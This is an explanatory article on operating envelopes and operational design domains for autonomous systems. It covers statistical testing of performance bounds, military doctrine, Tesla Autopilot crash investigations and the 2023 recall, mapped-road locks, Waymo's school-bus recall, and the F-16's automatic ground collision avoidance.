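# Operating envelopes for autonomous systems and the military doctrine that enforces them

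## What an operating envelope is and who enforces it

An operating envelope specifies the conditions in which people may use an autonomous system and the performance the system must reach in those conditions. Engineers, regulators and armed forces write envelopes for driver-assistance software, crewless ships, drones and missile defences because these systems work well in some conditions and badly in others. A person or mechanism must then keep the system within its envelope. Armed forces do this partly through engineering and partly through doctrine, the official principles for how a force fights.

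The idea of an operating envelope comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the region of speed, altitude and load in which it can fly safely. Below a certain speed, the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift. Above another, the air damages the structure. At great height, the air is too thin to hold the aircraft up. Load is the force on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and it rises in every turn. These limits depend on each other, so a list of separate maximum values would misdescribe the envelope. For example, stalling speed grows with the square root of the load n, so that V(n) = V(1) × √n. An aircraft that stalls at 100 km/h in level flight, where n = 1, will stall at 200 km/h in a turn that puts four times its weight on the wings.

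The idea carried over to unmanned aircraft mostly unchanged. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects the designer to set a "limit flight envelope" based on the aircraft's design limits, operational limitations, or both, so that the aircraft stays controllable in normal operation. Carmakers needed a broader concept because a car's computer has to handle weather, road layout and other people. They use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions that engineers designed a system to work in. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a road-vehicle definition that includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

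An operating envelope needs both an ODD and a performance bound, which is a measurable, numerical limit on behaviour or error that must hold inside the stated conditions. An aerodynamicist can calculate why a wing stalls, and a test pilot can confirm the speed at which it does, but an obstacle detector that relies on a neural network has no comparable threshold. It will miss some obstacles even in perfect weather, and engineers cannot trace a miss to one faulty line of code and repair it. Wiesbrock, who works on software testing, concludes that a single failure proves little about such a system and that only the failure rate over many representative cases can show whether it is good enough.

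### Conditions and a bound

Write C for the set of permitted conditions and c for any one of them, say "dusk, light rain, moderate traffic". Write m(c) for the system's measured performance on one occasion in condition c, and τ for the lowest acceptable value. The envelope is then the set C together with the requirement

Pr( m(c) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ for every c in C,

where δ is the failure rate that people have agreed to tolerate. The probability runs over repeated occasions in the same condition: the same light and the same rain, but a different obstacle at a different angle.

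The phrase "for every c in C" matters because an average over conditions depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the machine, so anyone who chooses the mix can raise or lower the result. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, which a developer has sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake. With dogs and cats in the proportion found in Germany, roughly three to four, the figure would be 90.7%.

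The problem remains even when the mix is right. Suppose a railway requires its detector to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 10⁸. In Wiesbrock's second example, the detector misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the system passes even though dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. A bound that must hold for every c rules this out, provided that whoever wrote C included skin colour among the conditions.

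Shipping has adopted the term "operational envelope" but uses it slightly differently. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced what it called the first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is voluntary and excludes warships. It defines the envelope as the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, while each system on board has its own ODD. A radar can be outside its ODD while the ship remains within its envelope, which the IMO calls a degraded state. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, likewise treats the envelope as an ODD plus the ship's configurations, its changes of state and the split of tasks between people and automation. The IMO sets no general figure for performance, but requires the safety "expected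 of a conventional ship" and leaves the applicant and the national authority to agree on the criteria. Rail engineers use different terms, which are covered in the discussion of unlisted conditions below.

### A survey boat

Suppose a small crewless boat maps a harbour floor by sonar while an operator watches from the shore. Its owner permits it to work in sea state 3 or lower (waves up to 1.25 metres), with visibility of at least 2 km, and no further than 5 km from the operator's station. Those limits are C. Under the bound, the boat must detect any obstacle the size of a kayak or larger from at least 300 metres away in at least 99% of encounters. So m(c) is the distance of first detection, τ is 300 metres and δ is 0.01.

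How many encounters would show that the boat meets the bound? Wiesbrock gives a standard formula:

n ≥ [ z(1−α) √(p(1−p)) + z(1−β) √(p₀(1−p₀)) ]² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest miss rate the owner will accept, p is the miss rate the engineers expect, α is the chance of rejecting a good boat, β is the chance of accepting a bad one, and z is the normal distribution value for each error chance. With p₀ = 0.01, p = 0.005 and both error chances at 5%, n is about 3,130 encounters.

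A shorter test requires the boat to get through 299 encounters without a miss. If it does, the owner can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. But a boat with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail this test about 78% of the time.

Either number applies to only one condition. If the owner divides C into three bands of sea state, two of visibility and two of distance, the longer test must cover twelve combinations and needs about 37,500 encounters. Nobody will stage that many at sea, so testers use simulation or settle for coarser bands. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the bands until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. He concedes that hardly anyone with realistic resources can do this systematically.

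### Four sets of conditions

So far C has been a single set. In practice, people who say that a system "works in" some condition may mean any of four things, and several of the failures in this field come from mixing them up. D is the set of conditions that the engineers designed for. T is the set in which someone has tested the system. A is the set in which someone with the authority to do so has permitted its use. X is the set of conditions that the system actually meets. For the boat they might look like this:

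| Set | Sea state | Visibility | Distance from station |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, designed for | up to 4 | 1 km or more | up to 10 km |
| T, tested | up to 3 | 2 km or more | up to 8 km |
| A, authorised | up to 3 | 2 km or more | up to 5 km |
| X, on one bad afternoon | 4 | 800 m | 4 km |

A should lie inside both D and T. Outside D, no engineer has worked out how the system fails or what it should do next, and a few lucky trials do not replace that work. Outside T, the design may be good, but nobody has measured whether the bound holds, so the authorisation relies on the designer's word. A may well be smaller than the overlap, as it is here, because the owner wants a margin or has only one recovery vessel.

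The IMO's approval process shows how an authority sets A. National authorities can attach operating conditions when they approve a ship, and during testing they can issue a provisional certificate limited to a stated period and area. They may also have to reopen an approval when its assumptions change, as in the IMO's example of a shore centre whose remote operators are approved to control one ship and then receive a second. The first ship and the weather are the same, but the operators now have half as much attention to give that ship, so the attention available is also an operating condition.

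On the bad afternoon in the table, X is outside A in two ways. Sea state 4 is inside D but outside T, so the designers believed the boat would cope, and they may be right. Visibility of 800 metres is outside D. The boat won't necessarily fail in either case. It might detect the next ten kayaks at 400 metres, and the operator might decide that the limits were too cautious and become more likely to exceed them again. But the owner can no longer rely on the 99% figure as evidence, because it describes other conditions and nobody knows what the figure is in these.

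A fallback is the safe action that a system takes when it leaves its envelope or is about to. The boat might stop, sound a signal and wait for recovery. The IMO defines a ship as being in an "unsafe state" if it is outside its envelope and has not entered a fallback state, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

X can also leave A along a dimension that nobody listed, which is harder to guard against. Low sun on wet water, for example, might blind the boat's camera on a day that satisfies all three limits. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an ODD from an operational domain model. An ODD starts from the system and lists the hazards it can handle. An operational domain model starts from the place, in this case a particular railway route, and lists the hazards that any system would meet there. Comparing the two lists can reveal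 gaps between D and X before they cause an accident. This method suits a railway line, where the track and signals stay put, better than it would suit a battlefield.

### Three places to enforce a limit

A written limit has no effect until it reaches a machine, a trained operator, or a level of command that can act on it. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) discusses all three.

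For the machine, the department recommends limits on how long and where an autonomous function may run, and on how far it may influence the vehicle's movement. Where no person can supervise in time, it suggests run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches the complex controller and takes over before the controller crosses a limit. Machine enforcement is fast and not subject to fatigue, but the machine must be able to measure what it is limiting. The survey boat can measure its distance from the station by satellite navigation, so a 5 km limit is simple to build in. A visibility limit is harder because fog impairs the camera needed to judge visibility.

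The operator, who can see the conditions outside, therefore has to enforce that limit. The Department of Defense holds that only authorised, qualified and trained personnel should operate an unmanned system, and that an operator should be able to take control or abort the mission where feasible. People can recognise situations that no designer foresaw, but they are slow and need to know what the limits are.

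Commanders act mostly before launch. For example, they can keep the boat in harbour if the forecast is bad. Under the department's guide, the human commander always retains authority to revoke or reassign control, but needs enough awareness of the situation and enough time to use it. Those conditions are hard to meet in a fast engagement.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen puts most of the weight on decisions made before launch. He distinguishes "mission autonomy", in which people decide what a system is to do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", the machine's freedom to act within those constraints. He argues that a weapon that selects its own targets can still be under human control because people set its boundaries in advance, often hundreds of people over months. Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that no control is needed afterwards. Schraagen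 accepts the point in principle, but replies that if a weapon then behaves in ways its users did not intend, its testing was inadequate and commanders should not have trusted it.

That reply is sound as long as X stays inside T. Schraagen himself doubts that it will. He describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use another country's system based on experts' assurance that it has been thoroughly tested, when the test conditions may not resemble the conditions of use. Constraints set in advance are reliable only to the extent that these conditions match, and in war an enemy tries to make them differ.

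Strict enforcement does not help if the limit is badly drawn. Schraagen gives the example of close-in gun systems that defend warships, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper. Operators set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed and angle of approach, and the gun engages anything within those ranges, including friendly targets.

### Policy, doctrine, TTPs and rules of engagement

Armed forces pass limits to commanders and crews through four kinds of document, which outsiders often lump together as "the rules". They differ in who issues them and in how much room they leave. In the United States the pattern is roughly this:

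| Document | Who issues it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, usually in a directive | The whole department, unless an official with the power to do so grants an exception |
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint forces; each service for its own | Commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise |
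| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Mostly service schools, doctrine centres and commands | Crews follow procedures step by step; tactics and techniques leave room to adapt |
| Rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense approves standing rules; commanders add rules for a mission | They are orders, and a breach can lead to court-martial |

Suppose a navy bought the survey boat. Policy might forbid any crewless vessel to enter service until its tests cover the conditions in which it is authorised to operate. Doctrine might advise commanders to send such boats ahead of crewed ships in unfamiliar water. A procedure would require the operator to check visibility every fifteen minutes and recall the boat if visibility fell to 2 km. Rules of engagement state when and against whom a force may use its weapons, so they would hardly matter unless someone armed the boat.

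The Department of Defense guide is engineering advice and belongs to none of these four classes. Programme managers may depart from it if they record their reasons, and it does not change the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

The people who know a limit can use any of the four documents to communicate it to the people who must respect it, but someone must first have measured it. If the navy never tested the boat in visibility below 2 km, its commanders can follow every paragraph and still not know at what visibility the boat stops detecting kayaks.

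### Automation complacency

Enforcement is least predictable at the operator, because of automation complacency, the tendency to check a usually reliable machine too little, which has little to do with carelessness. If a boat meets five obstacles a day and misses one in a hundred, its operator has a miss to catch about once every three weeks, and watching changes nothing on the other days.

Two related problems make it worse. The first, which Bainbridge described in 1983, is that people who no longer do a task lose the skill to take it back. The second is what Endsley in 2017 called the "automation conundrum". In Schraagen's summary, the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they must. An operator can easily suffer from both complacency, which is a failure of attention, and deskilling, which is a loss of ability.

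To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the boat misses 1% of obstacles and an alert operator catches nine in ten of those misses, so together they miss 0.1%. The manufacturer then halves the boat's miss rate to 0.5%, but the operator relaxes and catches only half of the misses. Together they now miss 0.25%, so the harbour is less safe even though the boat has improved. An owner who relies on the operator to enforce a limit therefore needs a performance bound for the boat and the operator together, tested with an operator who has already spent weeks of uneventful monitoring.

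## Tesla Autopilot and the limits of driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver supervises. The driver is usually a private owner with no training beyond the owner's manual, so Tesla cannot rely on drilled procedures as an armed force does with its crews. Tesla printed Autopilot's limits in the manual, but for years its software did not prevent drivers from using the system outside them. Accident investigators, a regulator and a jury have each examined the consequences.

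### How carmakers write an ODD

Carmakers take their vocabulary from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Under J3016, each automated feature can have its own operational design domain (ODD), so one car may have several, perhaps motorways for lane-keeping and car parks for self-parking.

J3016 has no checklist of the conditions that a carmaker should specify. The British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both provide one, under the same three headings. "Scenery" covers fixed features such as road type, junctions, curves and lane markings. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, light and radio connection. "Dynamic elements" covers other traffic and the car's own speed.

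*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a 2019 crash, lists the limits in Autopilot's manual. The table sorts them under the three headings. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how an engineer might turn each limit into something software can check.

| Heading | Limit in Tesla's manual | Invented version that software can check |
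|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Limited-access highways, not city streets | The map classes the road as a motorway |
| Scenery | Clear lane markings | The camera has tracked both lane lines for the last 200 m |
| Scenery | No winding roads with sharp curves | No curve in the next 1 km has a radius below 500 m |
| Environmental conditions | No bad weather with poor visibility | Visibility is at least 200 m |
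| Dynamic elements | No cross traffic | The map shows no level junction in the next 1 km |
| Dynamic elements | (none in the NTSB's list) | Speed is at most 120 km/h |

A reader with common sense can follow Tesla's wording, but a computer cannot apply "poor visibility" until an engineer has chosen a distance.

Even a full column of numbers leaves something out. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between parameters its ontology. Speed and visibility show why a carmaker needs both. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

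v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. With t = 2.5 seconds and a = 5 m/s², that comes to about 194 metres at 120 km/h and 125 metres at 90 km/h. If visibility drops to 130 metres, a car doing 90 km/h can still stop within the distance its driver can see, and a car doing 120 km/h cannot. A flat limit of 200 metres would switch the system off at both speeds, while a flat limit of 130 metres would allow both.

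### Who responds when the ODD ends

A system that enforces its own ODD has to check the conditions before it engages and while it drives, detect when it is about to leave the ODD, and then start a fallback. In J3016 the fallback ends in a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping on the hard shoulder with hazard lights on and stopping in a live traffic lane both qualify, though the second leaves a higher risk of a crash.

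J3016 grades systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of this work the human keeps:

| | Level 2 (partial automation) | Level 3 (conditional automation) | Level 4 (high automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who must notice that the ODD is ending | The driver | The system, which then asks the driver to take over | The system |
| Who carries out the fallback | The driver, without waiting for a warning | The driver, after the request | The system |

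Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The definition of Level 2 does not require the car to detect that it has left its ODD, because the driver should already be watching. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car may have nobody in the driver's seat.

In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, aimed its guidance on ODDs mainly at Levels 3 to 5. In its report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB argued that manufacturers should confine Level 2 systems to their ODDs too, because these systems have more limitations than highly automated ones.

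### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, and a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under its trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h). The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor the car braked, although the NTSB calculated from the road's shape that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

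Highway 27A is a divided road, but traffic can cross it, so it was outside the limits in the manual. The NTSB separates the "hard" constraints that Tesla built into the software from the "soft" ones that it gave drivers as instructions. The seat belt was a hard constraint because Autopilot would not engage unless the driver wore it. Road type was a soft one, even though the car had the data to enforce it. The software classed roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred" and used the class to set Autopilot's top cruising speed, but not to restrict where a driver could switch it on. On an undivided road earlier in the trip, the software allowed 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed Highway 27A as preferred and would have allowed 90 mph.

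The warning about cross traffic reflected a real engineering limit. Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it did not detect the truck. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking for that case in cars up to the 2016 model year, and the agency found no defect in Tesla's system. The engineers knew the limit, but drivers had to learn where to use Autopilot from a ten-page section of the manual that contained 16 warnings and four cautions.

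While Autopilot was on, the car monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel, which the weight of his hands could supply. Autopilot ran for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It displayed a warning seven times and added a chime six times. Touching the wheel restarted the warning sequence. If the driver had ignored every warning, the car would have slowed to a stop in its lane and flashed its hazard lights, but Autopilot had no fallback for a road unsuited to it.

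Tesla updated the software that September so that cars warned drivers sooner. After three warnings, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, shut off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

On 1 March 2019 a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway across US Highway 441, and a Model 3 on Autopilot went under the trailer at 69 mph (111 km/h), killing the car's driver. The surrounding five miles of highway had 34 side roads and private driveways. The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

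Tesla's attention check could not have helped the driver, because he hit the trailer 9.9 seconds after switching on Autosteer. At 69 mph, the first warning would appear only after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel, in which time a car travels more than 2,500 feet (770 metres). A check of the road type would have come as he switched on Autosteer, before he had handed over the steering.

Whether it would have saved him is less certain. He would still have had cruise control set to 69 mph, and the truck driver would still have failed to give way. The NTSB listed that failure first in its finding of probable cause, followed by the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. The evidence for that is weaker than at Williston. It consists of a few seconds without detectable torque and no braking for a truck in plain view, and his wife described him as vigilant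 when he used Autopilot. But having to steer would have given him more reason to look ahead. The NTSB named two failures of enforcement as contributing causes. Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it designed the system for, and NHTSA had no method of verifying that manufacturers built in such limits.

### Tesla's case for relying on the driver

After the Williston crash, the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked six carmakers to build safeguards that would confine Level 2 systems to their design conditions. By January 2020 it had rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo acceptable, while Tesla had not officially responded. The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying the safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so, but would use its authority if it found a defect trend or an incident in which a system "did not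 perform as designed". That criterion would not cover a crash like Williston, where Autopilot's failure to detect a crossing truck was consistent with its design and the problem was that a driver could use it on that road.

Tesla gave its reasons during the investigation of another crash, in Mountain View, California. It argued that, under J3016, ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

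Tesla was partly right about J3016, which does leave a Level 2 driver to judge when to switch the system on. But the standard's definition of an ODD covers Level 2 systems as well as higher-level ones, and Tesla had published limits of that kind in its own manual.

The safety argument is harder to dismiss, because an attentive driver may get real help from lane-keeping on a road with junctions, and a lock would take that away. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and few people would want a car to forbid it in town. But Tesla's position makes the driver's attention an operating condition, much as a shore operator's attention is for a crewless ship, so someone or something has to measure it. Torque on the wheel is a poor measure because, as the NTSB pointed out, driving is highly visual and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The board also cited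 research on automation complacency going back to 1993. On a road with cross traffic, the car relied entirely on the driver to see a crossing truck, and Autopilot made it easier for the driver to stop looking.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a broader investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. According to the car-news site InsideEVs, officials examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three categories. In one category, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities", and that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do.

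In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars built over eleven years. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company accepted that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It repeated that the driver operates the vehicle and is responsible for its movement.

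Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer or used it outside controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show that they were in charge of the car. In the same filing, Tesla described Autosteer as designed for controlled-access highways unless it is working with a separate feature for city streets. The update thus still allowed drivers to use Autosteer outside its ODD.

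Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes of updated cars and listed no injuries in them. Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million are weak evidence about the update without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. NHTSA's other findings are stronger evidence. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could readily reverse it. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera obscured and could find no difference from the old software in when the warnings began.

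By January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Owners did not have to visit a garage, so the recall could reach more of them than most older mechanical recalls could. But the figure does not measure whether drivers now keep to the limits.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that handles city streets but still needs a supervising driver. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The review covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns poor visibility and the effectiveness of the warnings (Mexico Business News, *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*). A road-type lock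 would do little to restrict a system sold for both city streets and highways. A visibility limit is harder to enforce by camera, as it was on the survey boat.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h). Autopilot was on, and he had bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, as Claims Journal reported in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

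Tesla has argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and that he alone was to blame. Searching the floor for a phone at 62 mph is reckless whatever the car is doing, but drivers are more likely to try it if they believe the car is monitoring the road. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee and still held Tesla liable, which is sensible if both points are true.

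In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding the evidence more than sufficient and Tesla's arguments not new (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, a coalition of business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the groups object to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" and to the size of the punitive award. If the court accepts the first objection, carmakers could find it easier to defend leaving out a safeguard that most competitors also leave out.

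The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects in the car and of McGee's mistaken beliefs about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

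### Cars that lock to mapped roads

General Motors built a road limit into the software of Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system it introduced in 2017. Drivers can turn it on only on roads that GM has mapped in advance, which at first were limited-access highways. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the system prompts the driver to take over when the mapped road ends. A system with the original restriction would not have engaged at Williston or Delray Beach. The technology was also available to other carmakers, since the NTSB noted in 2017 that existing systems could already determine whether a route suited their ODD.

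A lock based on map data can enforce only the conditions the map records. In 2018, Teslas using driver assistance hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, and a crash barrier in Mountain View. Both crashes happened on limited-access highways, where a lock based on road type would have let the drivers switch the system on. Preventing them would have required better detection or more attentive drivers.

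A lock may not improve attention either. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to watch the road at all times.

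The survey cannot show that the lock caused the confidence, because Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which the other two systems did not, and people who want a self-driving car may choose a different system from people who don't. Still, the result fits what is known about automation complacency. If a system will not engage on unsuitable roads, its driver can easily conclude that it is safe wherever it does engage.

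### Driverless taxis and school buses

At Level 4 the machine has to enforce the whole ODD because there may be no driver to do it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, confines its cars to mapped service areas, and passengers cannot direct them elsewhere. Waymo still had to recall its software in late 2025 because its cars had illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children.

Waymo completed a software remedy in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles, and the trade site CBT News reported that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy.

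The cars would have passed a location check on those streets, since Waymo had approved them for driving. They had difficulty with a school bus at the kerb with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. An engineer working through "dynamic elements" would certainly list buses but might not list that state separately, and a car could then treat the bus as a large parked vehicle to drive around. One could call this either a condition missing from the ODD or a failure to perform inside it, and the label affects the choice of remedy. Waymo could have shrunk the permitted conditions, for example by keeping its cars away from school routes at certain hours. It tried to improve the cars' behaviour instead, and NHTSA is now examining whether that worked.

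Engineers might hope to find missing conditions by starting from data rather than a checklist. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose building an ODD from recorded situations. Each situation becomes a point with a number for every parameter, such as speed or rainfall. Around each point i they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new situation x, they combine the functions:

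α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The situation counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose three recorded situations lie near x and give values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. If a situation that engineers marked as outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the bell that contributes most and repeats this until the score is low enough.

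Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on an aviation case. It can pick up dependencies that nobody has written down, like the one between speed and visibility. But people still have to choose the parameters. If nobody recorded whether the stop arm was out, no threshold can separate a school bus unloading children from an empty one parked at the same kerb, because both are the same point in the data.

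## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Tesla's warnings were meant to make an inattentive driver act, but the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to work even if the pilot cannot act. It enforces one limit, that the aircraft must not hit the ground, by taking over the controls. The manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and the US Air Force has used it since late 2014.

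In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the student's instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

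### From prediction to recovery

NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists four parts: a navigation system, a digital map of terrain heights, algorithms that judge how close a collision is, and an autopilot. They work together in this order:

1. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's position and motion, and the software predicts the path that the aircraft would follow through a recovery.
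2. The software compares that path with the terrain map stored on board.
3. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the pilot, who can still pull up unaided.
4. If the pilot does nothing and the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

The software responds when the aircraft's predicted path meets the ground, regardless of why the aircraft is diving. The response is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target.

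Auto GCAS needs working inputs. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why Taiwan's jets still lacked the system. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on its absence. Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer, he said, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

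### How high the recovery must start

The trigger height can be estimated from the geometry of a pull-up. At a load of n, the wings produce n times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels roughly one of those, which leaves n − 1 to bend the flight path upwards. At speed V the aircraft then follows a circle of radius V²/(g(n − 1)), where g is 9.81 m/s². If it starts in a dive at angle γ below the horizontal, the height it loses before it is level is about

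V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)).

At 250 m/s (900 km/h), in a 30° dive with a 5 g pull, that comes to about 213 metres. The aircraft also sinks at V sin γ, or 125 m/s, until the pull takes effect, so a one-second delay adds 125 metres. Recovery must therefore start about 340 metres above the ground, plus any safety buffer.

The height changes a great deal with speed and dive angle:

| Speed | Dive angle | Lost in a 5 g pull-up | Lost in a one-second delay | Height at which recovery must start |
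|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 10° | 24 m | 43 m | 68 m |
| 150 m/s | 30° | 77 m | 75 m | 152 m |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 213 m | 125 m | 338 m |
| 250 m/s | 60° | 796 m | 217 m | 1,013 m |

No fixed minimum altitude suits all four cases. A floor of 1,013 metres would stop a pilot from flying low over a valley, and a floor of 68 metres would be useless in a steep dive.

The formula assumes constant speed, although gravity accelerates a diving jet and a hard pull slows it. It also assumes that the full 5 g arrives at once, that the wings are already level and that the ground is flat. It treats gravity's pull across the flight path as constant, although it is slightly weaker in a dive. Correcting this alone gives 210 metres instead of 213. The assumption of level wings matters far more, because an inverted jet has to roll upright before a pull will take it away from the ground.

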